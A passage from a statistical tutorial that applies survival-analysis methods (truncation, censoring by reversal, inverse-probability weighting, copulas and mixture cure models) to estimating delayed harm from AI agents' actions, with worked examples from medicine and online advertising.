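This selection is called left truncation. It is worse than right-censoring in one respect, because the 20 early harms are missing from the data entirely, while a censored action is still there with an incomplete time. Reviewed actions are also left-truncated, since they enter the reviewed group at age 7. Moving them into that group on day 7 applies the same correction.

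The correction assumes that age at entry is unrelated to the time to harm, given recorded features such as the model's version. This is similar to the assumption of independent censoring. The correction also cannot estimate risk at ages when no actions were observed. With the 80 older changes alone, we could estimate a 10% risk from day 30 to day 60, but not the risk in the first 30 days. Small numbers at early ages can also distort the estimate of S at all later ages. If only one action is at risk on day 2 and it causes harm that day, the factor for that day is zero, and the estimate of S stays at zero however many actions enter later.

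### Faults found open on a given day

An audit for hidden faults selects for long delays in the same way. Suppose an agent merges two faults every day, one that causes harm after 10 days and one that causes harm after 100. The mean time to harm is 55 days. On any given day, the faults that have not yet caused harm are the last 10 of the quick kind and the last 100 of the slow kind. An auditor who finds all 110 and follows each until it causes harm gets a mean of (10 × 10 + 100 × 100)/110, or about 92 days, because only one in eleven of the faults found is the quick kind, compared with half of all faults merged. An operator who relied on the audit would greatly overestimate the time available for repairs.

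Length bias arises when an audit samples only the faults that are open on a given day. If faults arrive at a steady rate, the chance that a fault is open that day is proportional to how long it stays open. The mean time to harm among open faults is then the true mean plus the variance divided by the true mean, so the bias is largest where times to harm vary most. Recording the faults' ages on the day of the audit doesn't help. It gives a mean of about 46 days, because open faults are on average halfway to harm when they are audited.

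One repair is to weight each fault by one over its time to harm. The 10 quick faults then have a total weight of 10 × 1/10 = 1, the 100 slow ones have 100 × 1/100 = 1, and the weighted mean is 55 days again. But this works only if faults have been arriving steadily. If the agent began work only 50 days before the audit, there are just 50 slow faults to find. The total weights become 1 and 0.5, and the estimate drops to 40 days.

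The corrected risk set works despite this because it requires no assumption about arrivals. Of the 60 faults in that audit, 20 were younger than 10 days, and the auditor could see only these cause harm at age 10. Half of them do, which gives the correct value of S = 0.5 after day 10. The auditor needs the date each fault began, which is on record for merged code but often isn't for infections or diseases in medicine. *Analyzing left-truncated and right-censored infectious disease cohort data with interval-censored infection onset* deals with HIV data in which the people under observation tend to have long incubation periods and the date of infection is uncertain.

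### Databases of harms that have already surfaced

An incident database over-represents short delays because it includes an action only after the harm has occurred. Suppose an agent's actions in each of January, February and March lead to 100 harms, of which 50 occur in the same month as the action, 30 in the next month and 20 in the month after that. If people report every harm immediately and the database closes at the end of March, it will contain 230 harms, of which 150 (65%) occurred in the same month as the action, compared with 50% of all the harms those actions eventually cause.

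| Month of action | Harm in the same month | One month later | Two months later | In the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| February | 50 | 30 | still to come | 80 |
| March | 50 | still to come | still to come | 50 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 20 | 230 |

Of the 230 harms in the database, 65% came in the same month as the action, although the true share is 50%. The mean lag also seems to fall, from 0.7 months for January's actions to 0.4 for February's and zero for March's, but harm is not coming faster.

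To correct this right truncation, the analyst starts from the longest lag and works backwards. Only harms from January's actions could appear with a lag of two months. Of those 100 harms, 20 did, so 80% of lags are shorter than two months. Harms from both January's and February's actions could appear with a lag of one month. Those two months have 160 harms with a lag of at most one month, and 60 of these have a lag of exactly one month, so the other 62.5% appeared in the same month as the action. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.625 gives 50%, the correct share of all harms that appear in the same month as the action.

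Let T be the lag from an action to the resulting harm, R the time from the action to the closing date of the database, and r* the largest R. For each lag u, let d be the number of cases with T = u and n the number with T ≤ u ≤ R. Then F(t)/F(r*) is the product of 1 − d/n over all lags u greater than t. This is the left-truncation correction with time reversed. As u decreases from r*, a case enters n when u reaches its R and leaves once u falls below its T. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, call d/n the reverse-time hazard and use it to compare groups.

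Statisticians took up this problem in the early years of AIDS. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, point out that doctors could firmly date infections from blood transfusions. But doctors learned of an infection only once the patient had fallen ill. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, analysed cases reported to the US Centers for Disease Control, each with a date of infection and a date of diagnosis. Nobody knew how many others had received infected blood and were still well. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, also treated the problem in reverse time.

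### Why the share of harmful actions is missing

The left-hand side of the formula is the ratio F(t)/F(r*), and no amount of such data can determine F(t) and F(r*) separately. A case with lag t is in the database only because its lag was at most R, so the probability of seeing that lag is f(t)/F(R), where f is the rate at which F rises. Dividing every value of F by ten also divides f by ten, which leaves this ratio unchanged. In the example, the agent may have carried out 1,000 actions a month, 10% of which caused harm within three months, or 100,000 actions a month, 0.1% of which did, and the database would be the same in both cases. Estimating the share of actions that cause harm therefore requires a count of all actions, including the harmless ones, in addition to the harm reports.

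Kalbfleisch and Lawless met the same limit with AIDS data, and found it hard to estimate the total number of people infected or the percentiles of the incubation period. The *coxrt vignette*, which documents software for right-truncated data, uses patients infected from January 1983 onwards and diagnosed by 30 June 1986. These data therefore exclude any incubation period longer than three and a half years, though such periods were possible. The analyst has to assume what fraction of incubation periods were longer, because it cannot be estimated from these data.

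That assumption matters even for comparing two groups. The vignette estimates a hazard ratio, the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other, for patients aged 59 or under relative to older patients. The ratio is 3.2 if no incubation period exceeds three and a half years, and 7.7 if 55% of incubation periods in the older group do. In the vignette's simulations, a short follow-up makes two groups with very different times to event look almost the same. Two AI systems whose harms arrive at different speeds could look just as similar in a recently started incident database.

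A correction for truncation also assumes that lags have the same distribution throughout. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, found that this was false for cyber incidents, which people often report months or years later. They estimated the distribution of lags within moving two-year windows, working backwards from the longest lag, and fitted a curve to each estimate. They then divided each month's count by the share of its incidents expected to have been reported so far. In the example above, March's 50 harms divided by 0.5 would give 100. Reported cyber incidents were falling in the most recent months, but the corrected counts were rising.

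They then checked the corrections against the reports that came in over the following year. The corrections made at the end of 2017 were too low for recent months, while those made at the end of 2018 were mostly too high, except for the most recent months. The direction of the correction seems much more reliable than its size.

### Lags in AI incident databases

Published lags for AI incidents run from the harm to the report. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the key fields of the AI Incident Database. The only dates among them are those of the incident and of each report's publication and submission, so there is no date for the AI system's action. Some entries also involve no actual harm, because the database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to the editors' guide quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

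*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) has the largest set of lags from the start of harm to the record date. It draws on 9,001 incidents from several databases, 4,276 of which have a date for the start of harm. Where both dates are known, the median lag is 117 days, and the middle half of the lags runs from 5 to 485 days. Some of this lag comes from rounding. When a record gives only a month or a year for the start of harm, the study uses the first day of that period, which can add up to a year to the lag. The study's main question is whether companies had disclosed a risk before it caused harm. Dating every incident by its record date would have moved 106 incidents into the "previously disclosed" category, because the companies filed their disclosures after the harm began but before the record date.

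*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports lags for two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database. The mean lag for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles was 170 days. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17 days. Of these, 97.7% appeared within four months, whereas those before 2019 often took years.

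People may now notice deepfakes much faster, but right truncation would also make lags appear to shorten over time. The deepfake data end in September 2025, so they can include an incident from that July only if its lag was a few months at most, while an incident from 2018 had seven years to surface. The 97.7% is calculated from the observed lags. Abraham and colleagues use it to scale up recent counts, by as much as five times for the latest month, and they acknowledge that the result will be too low if some lags are longer than those seen so far. They also discard negative lags and lags of more than five years.

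The mean lag depends heavily on long-lag cases, which a data cut-off excludes. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the lags in the self-driving incidents, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve with mean 2.84 and standard deviation 2.59. If the unit is days, the curve has a median of 17 days and a mean of about 490, nearly three times the observed mean, and it puts about 4% of lags beyond the five-year cut-off.

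Self-driving cars also offer a rare check on how complete the AI Incident Database is, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the state registered up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents a month. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant, so delay explains little of the difference. The database relies on press coverage, and correcting for reporting delay can't recover collisions that journalists never cover.

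## When harmful actions are reverted or monitoring stops

The way observation ends can bias a record as much as the way it begins. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and reviewers flag 100 as suspicious. The reviewers immediately revert 50 of the flagged actions, chosen at random. Within 90 days, 10 of the 50 flagged actions still in place cause harm, as do 9 of the 900 unflagged ones.

Dropping the 50 reverted actions leaves 19 harms among 950, or 2.0%. But the reverted actions were as risky as the other flagged actions, 20% of which caused harm, so without the reversals we would expect about 10 more harms, for a total risk of about 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is also 2.0%, because it assigns the reverted actions the average risk of those still under observation, most of which had not been flagged. The assumption of independent censoring fails here because actions were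 reverted for a reason that also predicted harm.

### Why observation ends

Some endings have nothing to do with danger, and some do not even stop the action from causing harm.

| How observation ends | Can the action still cause harm? | Link with danger |
|---|---|---|
| The study closes on a fixed date | Yes | None, if the system has not changed |
| Logs go missing | Yes | None if a routine deletes them at a fixed age, strong if the failure that causes harm also destroys the log |
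| Somebody reverts the action | Usually not | Strong if people revert what looks risky |
| The operator shuts the system down | Yes, if its effects outlast it | None for a planned retirement, strong after an incident |

Gaps in the logs can look harmless even when they are related to problems with the AI's actions. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes this problem in medicine, where patients who respond badly to a drug may move to another hospital and disappear from the study. These are also the patients most likely to stop taking the drug. Similarly, a team that has trouble with an agent's code might move it to a server that the operator doesn't monitor.

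When an operator shuts down an agent, an analyst should check two things. The first is whether the agent's past actions can still cause harm, because code it merged keeps running after the shutdown, even though observation may have ended. The second is whether the operator shut it down because one action caused harm. If so, the records of all its other actions end that day too, although those actions may share the same flaw.

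Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, found substantial errors in Kaplan–Meier estimates only where censoring was heavy and closely related to risk. They calculated the estimates for a population of five equal groups with death rates of 1 to 5. When each group's censoring rate was twice its death rate, Kaplan–Meier estimated the probability of death at 52% when it was really 60%, and at 69% when it was really 80%. When the groups with the highest death rates had the lowest censoring rates, the estimates were too high, at 68% and 91%. Censoring by reversal is closely related to risk when reviewers are competent, because they are meant to revert the actions most likely to cause harm.

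### Risk with reversals and risk without them

The harm an agent's actions cause can mean either the harm that occurs while people keep reverting actions or the harm that would occur if nobody reverted them. In the example, these are 1.9% and 2.9%, respectively.

A reversal that makes harm impossible is a competing event when the analyst is estimating the risk of harm with reversals, because the reversed action is known never to cause harm. The same reversal is censoring when the analyst is estimating the risk without reversals, because nobody knows what the action would have done if left in place. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that whether a competing event counts as censoring depends on the question.

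Of the ten actions from the start of the report, two caused harm, on days 10 and 40, and the records of three others ended on day 20. If those three records ended because people reverted the actions, the probability of harm within 60 days with reversals is 2 in 10, or 20%. Dividing by all ten actions is correct here because reversal closed the three cases, though it was wrong when they were still open. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 25% now estimates the risk without reversals, and only if the reverted actions were no riskier than the rest.

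When some records are also censored for ordinary reasons, the analyst needs the cumulative incidence estimator. Let U(t) be the probability that neither harm nor reversal has occurred by time t. The analyst estimates U by Kaplan–Meier, counting both harms and reversals as events. An action can cause its first harm on a given day only if it has got that far without either, so each harm day adds

U just before that day × d/n

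to the probability of harm, where d is the number of harms that day and n the number of actions at risk. Suppose that on day 20 people reverted only one of the three actions, while the logs of the other two went missing.

| Day | At risk | What happens | U just before | Added to the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | one harm | 1.00 | 1.00 × 1/10 = 0.100 |
| 20 | 9 | one reversal, then two logs go missing | 0.90 | none |
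| 40 | 6 | one harm | 0.80 | 0.80 × 1/6 = 0.133 |

The total is 23.3%. It lies between 20% and 25% because the two actions with missing logs may still cause harm, while the reverted one can't. The estimate still requires the censoring from missing logs to be independent.

This estimator assumes that an action cannot cause harm after it is reverted. If an agent has already sent confidential data to an outsider, undoing the change that allowed it will not bring the data back. In such cases, the operator has to keep observing reverted actions and count any later harm.

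These figures can differ widely, as they do for kidney patients. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, followed 2,045 people who had started dialysis, of whom 749 later received a transplant and 248 died after receiving one. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated probability of dying within ten years was 59% to 62% if nobody received transplants and 43% with transplants at recent rates. The probability of dying before receiving a transplant was 34%. For an agent's actions, the corresponding figures are the risk of harm without reversals, the total risk of harm with reversals, and the risk of harm before any reversal.

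Analysts often choose between these without saying so. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. Five studies censored patients at transplantation, which implicitly estimates the risk without transplants, and none explained this. Another five did not report how they handled transplants.

### Which risk to check a prediction against

An evaluator that gives a probability of harm before an action should state which risk the probability refers to, and the operator should check the probability against that same risk. Which risk to use depends on the decision.

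The risk with reversals is the relevant figure if the operator is deciding whether to let the agent act and the same reviewers will go on reverting actions, because it describes the harm the operator will face. The operator needs the risk without reversals to decide whether to revert an action, how many reviewers to employ, or whether to let the agent act where nobody can undo the result. Van Geloven and colleagues likewise argue that only the untreated risk can inform a decision to treat a patient.

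Confusing the two can make an accurate evaluator seem wrong. In the opening example, an evaluator that gives actions of the flagged kind a 20% probability of harm is right about the risk without reversals. But only 10 of the 100 flagged actions cause harm, because reviewers revert half of them. An operator who checks the prediction against those outcomes will conclude that it is twice the true risk. If the operator then retrains the evaluator to predict 10%, decides that this risk is tolerable and stops reverting actions, the risk will return to 20%.

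Van Geloven and colleagues describe this danger for QRISK3, a model that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers used data from patients who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored whether those patients started taking them later. A doctor who reads the predicted risk as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may treat too few patients.

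A risk with reversals applies only while the reversal policy stays the same. If reviewers become quicker, the recorded harm falls even though the agent is as dangerous as before. The risk without reversals avoids this problem, so it is better for comparing agents whose operators revert at different rates, but it is much harder to estimate.

### Bounds that need no assumption

In a different hypothetical set of 1,000 actions followed for 90 days, 10 caused harm, people reverted 200 before they caused any, and 790 stayed in place without causing harm. The risk with reversals is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Without reversals, the risk could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the reverted actions would have caused harm within the 90 days, to 21% (210 in 1,000), if all of them would have.

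More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which assumes independent censoring, is between 1.00% and 1.25%, depending on when the reversals took place relative to the harms. This is very close to the optimistic end of the range.

If no actions were reverted, the probability of harm by a given time would be at least the probability of harm before reversal, and at most the probability that either harm or reversal has occurred. Over ten years, the 50-year-old dialysis patient had a 34% probability of dying before getting a transplant and a 5% probability of surviving without one. Without further assumptions, the ten-year risk of death if there were no transplants could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 95%. The estimate of 59% to 62% depends on assumptions about how doctors allocated the kidneys.

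The width of the range equals the share of actions that people reverted by the horizon, so the bounds are usable for an operator who reverts 1% of actions but nearly useless for one who reverts 20%.

### Why the records cannot show the dependence

An analyst cannot test for independent censoring by checking whether a model that assumes it fits the data. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that for any joint distribution of T and C, there is one with T and C independent that produces exactly the same observed records. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit perfectly even when T and C are dependent.

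His example, in arbitrary time units, can be put in terms of harm and reversal. Let T be the time at which harm would come if nobody intervened and C the time of reversal, with

P(T > t, C > s) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2s − 0.02ts).

Setting s to zero gives the true survival function without reversals, S(t) = exp(−0.1t), which has a constant hazard of 0.1. An analyst can observe only the hazard of harm among actions still in place at time t. Because the 0.02ts term makes T and C dependent, that hazard is 0.1 + 0.02t, which rises steadily.

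If T and C were independent, with hazards of 0.1 + 0.02t for harm and 0.2 + 0.02t for reversal, harms and reversals would occur at exactly the same rates as before. No number of records could therefore distinguish this model from the dependent one. But the survival function without reversals would be exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which gives an 86% probability of harm by t = 10, compared with 63% under the dependent model.

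Later work got around the theorem by adding assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded features, combined with a standard regression model, identify the distribution. *Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) shows that the dependence can sometimes be identified if the analyst specifies the mathematical family of each distribution and of the link between them. In Tsiatis's example, an analyst who assumes that the hazard without reversals is constant would attribute the rise to dependence. That is correct if the hazard is constant and wrong if it really does rise, and the records fit both cases equally well.

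### Weighting the actions that stayed in place

If reviewers record why they revert actions, the analyst can use those reasons to estimate what the risk of harm would be if no actions were reverted. The method, inverse probability of censoring weighting, gives more weight to each action that stayed under observation so that it also represents similar actions that did not.

In the opening example, a flagged action had a one in two chance of staying in place, so each one that stayed counts as two flagged actions. Every unflagged action stayed, so each counts once.

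| Group | Actions | Still in place | Chance of staying, G | Weight, 1/G | Harms | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 900 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Dividing the 29 weighted harms by all 1,000 actions gives 2.9%.

When reversals can happen at any time, the weight for a harm is one over the probability that an action with the same features x would still be under observation when the harm occurs. The estimate of F(τ) is the sum of Δ/G(Y | x) over all actions with Y ≤ τ, divided by the total number of actions. To see why this works, suppose an action would cause harm at time T. The analyst sees the harm only if observation lasts until T, which has probability G(T | x) if censoring is independent given x. The harm therefore contributes 1/G(T | x) with probability G(T | x) and zero otherwise, so each harm that would occur by τ counts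 once on average, including those that reversals prevented.

The analyst usually has to estimate G. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the usual procedure in clinical trials. A regression estimates each participant's probability of being censored at each visit from features known by then. G is the product of the probabilities of avoiding censoring at every visit so far. Suppose reviewers revert 10% of flagged actions each day and never revert unflagged ones. An action that has spent three days flagged has a G of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a weight of 1.37.

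The weights that correct for reverted actions or stopped monitoring can use warnings that appear after the action, even though an evaluator could not have known them beforehand. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* does this for patients waiting for a liver. Doctors use the latest blood results to decide on transplants, and those results also predict death. The model predicts 90-day mortality from earlier results, but its weights use the later ones to correct for patients who left the list. Warnings can also predict harm themselves, and similar weights can correct forecast scores when some outcomes are missing.

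Another method weights every action still under observation at time t by 1/G(t | x), whether or not it later causes harm. In the example, the 40 harmless flagged actions count double and the 891 harmless unflagged ones count once. This gives 971 in 1,000 without harm, and so 2.9% with harm, as before. *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (2026) notes that weighting each action once and updating its weight over time rest on related arguments but can give different estimates in finite samples.

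### When the weights fail

The weights depend on three assumptions. Exchangeability means that, among actions with the same recorded features and history, reversal is unrelated to the harm the action would have caused. Suppose the reviewers had reverted the worse half of the flagged actions instead of choosing at random, and 40% of the reverted actions would have caused harm. The risk without reversals would then be 3.9%, but the records would be identical, so the weighted estimate would still be 2.9%. Tsiatis's result also applies within each group of similar actions.

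Van Geloven and colleagues say that only the people who made the treatment decisions can verify such an assumption. An operator should therefore ask reviewers what they looked at and log their answers. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) questions whether measured features can ever fully capture the differences between patients who have a competing event and those who do not. This may be less of a problem for AI actions when the reviewer is a program, because the operator can log everything the program used.

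A program that reverts actions by a fixed rule is likely to violate positivity, the requirement that every kind of action has some chance of staying under observation. Suppose it reverts all 100 flagged actions. Their probability of staying under observation, G, is zero, so their weight, 1/G, is undefined. The 900 unflagged actions still produce 9 harms, and an analyst who ignores the problem will report a risk of 1.0%, which applies only to unflagged actions. The risk for all 1,000 actions could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the reverted actions would have caused harm, to 10.9%, if all of them would have. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) states that even with independent censoring, the distribution of the event time T can be recovered only at times when the probability of still being under observation is above zero.

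Near-violations also make the estimate unreliable. If reviewers revert 98 of 100 flagged actions at random, each of the remaining two has a weight of 50. The estimate will be 0.9%, 5.9% or 10.9%, depending on whether none, one or both cause harm. It is right on average, but if the risk of a flagged action is 20%, it will be 0.9% nearly two-thirds of the time.

One way to estimate the risk without reversals is to leave a random share of flagged actions in place, choosing only from those whose possible harm the operator can contain. The estimate then covers only actions of that kind. Another way is to shorten the time horizon. If the program never reverts an action before day 7, its records support an estimate up to that day.

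The remaining assumption, consistency, is that an action left in place in the real records would have had the same effects in a world without reversals. Young and colleagues consider this a particular problem when the competing event is death from another cause, because nobody can say what intervention would eliminate it. Reversals are easier to handle because an operator can stop making them. But the assumption fails if developers check more carefully once they know that nobody will undo a bad change.

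### Varying the assumed dependence

If exchangeability is doubtful, the analyst can assume different degrees of dependence and see how much the estimate changes. Slud and Rubinstein measure this dependence by the ratio of the hazard among censored units to the hazard among units still under observation at the same time. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and ratios of zero and infinity give the two bounds.

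If all 200 reversals in the earlier example of 1,000 actions took place at the start, the other 800 actions had a 1.25% risk of harm. If the reverted actions had the same hazard, the overall risk without reversals is also 1.25%. If their hazard was five times as high, the overall risk is 2.2%, and at twenty times as high it is 5.4%. It reaches 15% only when their hazard is about 100 times as high. An operator who is confident that reviewers are not that good at spotting danger can rule out much of the range up to 21%.

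Slud and Rubinstein applied the method to 167 men in a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating heart attacks as the event and other causes as censoring. At 51 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of death from a heart attack was 69%. The bounds without assumptions were 57% and 83%, and assuming a ratio between one half and two narrowed them to 64% and 74%.

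Copulas are a more common way to express the dependence. A copula is a function that combines the separate distributions of T and C into a joint one. *Permutation Tests Based on the Copula‐Graphic Estimator* uses a convenient class of copulas, called Archimedean, in which a chosen decreasing function φ links the two:

φ(P(T > t, C > s)) = φ(S(t)) + φ(G(s)).

Setting s equal to t gives φ(U(t)) = φ(S(t)) + φ(G(t)), where U(t) is again the probability that neither harm nor reversal has occurred. The analyst can estimate U directly. A harm changes S but not G, so on each harm day φ(S) rises by the same amount as φ(U). The copula-graphic estimator adds up these rises to get φ(S(t)), then inverts φ to get S(t). If φ(u) is −log u, T and C are independent and the result is the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

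The Clayton copula, a common choice, has φ(u) = (u^(−θ) − 1)/θ, where θ sets the strength of the dependence. Suppose again that people reverted three of the ten actions on day 20, and let θ be 2. On day 10, U falls from 1 to 0.9 and φ(U) rises by 0.117. On day 40, U falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and φ(U) rises by 0.611. The two increases add up to 0.728, so S(60) is (1 + 2 × 0.728)^(−1/2), or 0.64, and the probability of harm by day 60 without reversals is 36%.

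Analysts usually report the dependence as Kendall's tau, which for the Clayton copula is θ/(θ + 2). Tau runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the actions that would cause harm sooner are also the ones people tend to revert sooner.

| Assumed Kendall's tau | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm by day 60 without reversals | 20% | 25% | 29% | 36% | 47% | 50% |

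The extremes match the bounds for these ten records. *The C-index illusion* (2026) varies tau in the same way, from 0 to 0.75, to test how the assumed dependence affects a survival model's weighted scores.

We can't tell from the records alone which column is right, and a different copula with the same tau could give different figures, so we need other evidence. For example, an operator could rerun a random sample of reverted actions in an isolated copy of the system and count how many cause harm. This would catch a setting that crashes the system under heavy load, but it would miss a flaw that is dangerous only once an attacker finds it, because the isolated copy has no attackers.

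## Actions that will never cause harm

Most of an AI agent's actions will probably never cause harm. If an action has caused no harm after 90 days, its record doesn't show whether it never will or whether the harm is still to come. To estimate how much harm is still to come, an analyst has to work out what share of actions will ever cause harm and how long those actions take to cause it.

### The mixture cure model

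The mixture cure model separates the two:

S(t) = (1 − π) + π·S_u(t).

Here π is the share of actions that will ever cause harm, so 1 − π is the never-harm fraction. S_u(t) is the probability that an action that will eventually cause harm has not done so by time t. As S_u falls to zero, S levels off at 1 − π. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 actions could cause harm, each with a hazard of 0.0366 per day, so π = 3% and S_u(t) = exp(−0.0366t).

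The model comes from cancer research. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to a 1949 paper by Boag, who saw that the survival times of patients who died of cancer roughly followed a log-normal distribution. But if most patients had started treatment early, an analysis ten years later would also find a large group alive and free of symptoms. Boag concluded that treatment had permanently cured some of them, and he fitted a model that included a cured share to data on 121 women with breast cancer. Berkson and Gage developed the model further in 1952.

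An action can count as never causing harm even if a negligible risk remains. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody is immune to death, so in studies of mortality people count as cured once their hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. Merged code that could in theory fail in a century can count as harmless in the same sense. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also note that a cure model describes proportions in a population and is not a tool for classifying individuals.

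Different features can affect π and the lag, and *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) allows a separate set for each. For example, π might depend on whether a script has permission to delete files, while the lag depends on how often it runs.

### The same model in online advertising

Advertisers want to know what share of clicks on an ad lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, which can come weeks after the click. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with the clicks that have not yet converted by adding a model of the delay. Each click has a probability p of ever converting, and the delay among those that will convert has a constant hazard λ. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed records under given values of p and λ, is a product with one factor per click:

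- A click that converted after a delay d contributes p·λ·exp(−λd).
- A click that is still open after an elapsed time e contributes 1 − p + p·exp(−λe).

The second expression is a sum because a click can be open for two reasons. Either it will never convert, with probability 1 − p, or it will convert but has not done so yet, with probability p·exp(−λe).

When Chapelle's model is applied to harm, π replaces p. The delay d is Y for an action with Δ = 1, and the elapsed time e is Y for an action with Δ = 0. In the original model, both p and λ depend on the features of the click.

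The method needs independent censoring. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumption for clicks. As before, if newer versions of an agent are safer, the features have to include the agent's version.

### Fitting the model by expectation-maximisation

Estimating π and λ would be easy if the analyst knew which open actions would eventually cause harm. Expectation-maximisation replaces this missing knowledge with probabilities and alternates between two steps.

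In the expectation step, the analyst uses the current values of π and λ to calculate the probability that each open action will eventually cause harm:

w = π·exp(−λY) / (1 − π + π·exp(−λY)).

Actions that have already caused harm have w = 1. In the maximisation step, the new π is the average of w over all actions, and the new λ is the number of observed harms divided by the sum of w·Y. When π and λ depend on features, a numerical search replaces these two formulas.

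In the ten-action example, suppose the analyst first guesses that π is 50% and the mean lag is 50 days, so λ = 0.02. Then w is 0.40 for each of the three records that ended on day 20 and 0.23 for each of the five that ended on day 60. With w = 1 for each of the harms on days 10 and 40, the w values add up to 4.36, so the new π is 44%. The w·Y values add up to 143.5, so the new λ is 2/143.5, a mean lag of 72 days. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the analyst repeats the steps until the values converge.

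An action that has been open for much longer than the typical lag has a weight w near zero, so the model counts it as harmless. An action the agent carried out this morning has a w of almost exactly π, so it adds almost no information.

With only ten records, the procedure's final estimates are very unreliable. If the analyst chooses the best λ for each value of π, the records are 93% as likely under π = 30% as under π = 100%. But the implied probability of harm within a year is 30% in the first case and 83% in the second.

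### What later advertising models changed

The constant hazard was the first part of Chapelle's model that others replaced. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a widely used public dataset of clicks, 60% of the conversions within 30 days happened on the first day and 80% within seven days. With a single constant hazard, 60% on the first day would mean 99.8% by day seven. Letting λ vary between clicks lengthens the tail, but only as far as the recorded features explain the differences between them.

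*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) builds the hazard from overlapping bumps along the time axis, with heights that depend on the features. It also fits the model by expectation-maximisation, and the model predicted conversions better than the constant-hazard version on real data. Wang and colleagues instead divide the delay into days, with a final category for delays longer than T days, and use a neural network to predict the category.

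Both methods describe the observed delays more flexibly, but neither provides information about longer ones. In the first, the modelled hazard falls towards zero after the last bump, regardless of the true hazard. In the second, a click in the last category looks the same during the first T days as one that never converts. Wang and colleagues argue that such late conversions are few enough to treat as noise, but assuming the same about late harm would be dangerous.

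*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Twitter that predicts clicks on video ads without modelling the delay. It trains on every ad as a negative example as soon as a user sees it, and adds a positive copy if a click follows. If the true click rate is 10%, there are 10 positive copies for every 100 negatives, so positives make up 10/110 of the data, or 9.1%. Dividing the positive share by the negative share gives back 10%. This correction depends on the clicks having arrived, so it could not account for harm that is still to come.

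A simpler change is to predict only whether a conversion happens within a fixed window. Li and colleagues set a maximum delay of 30 days, after which every label is final. Of the methods they compared, only their own did better than waiting a well-chosen time before training.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpolation*, estimate the probability of conversion within any window between one day and seven days from predictions at those two. One of their formulas assumes the same mixture as Chapelle's. In the notation for harm, the share of the harm between horizons τ₁ and τ₃ that comes by an intermediate horizon τ₂ is

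(exp(−λτ₁) − exp(−λτ₂)) / (exp(−λτ₁) − exp(−λτ₃)).

Both the numerator and the denominator contain π, so it cancels. An operator with probabilities of harm at 30 and 90 days can therefore interpolate to 60 days without knowing the never-harm fraction, but would need that fraction to extrapolate to ten years.

### Why short records cannot determine the never-harm fraction

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions have caused harm by day 90, and the harms occurred at an almost constant rate. The following three models all have an exponential lag and match that 1%.

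| π | Mean lag in days | Harm by day 45 | Harm by day 90 | Harm within one year | Harm within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 854 | 0.513% | 1.00% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 4,455 | 0.503% | 1.00% | 3.9% | 28% |
| 100% | 8,955 | 0.501% | 1.00% | 4.0% | 33% |

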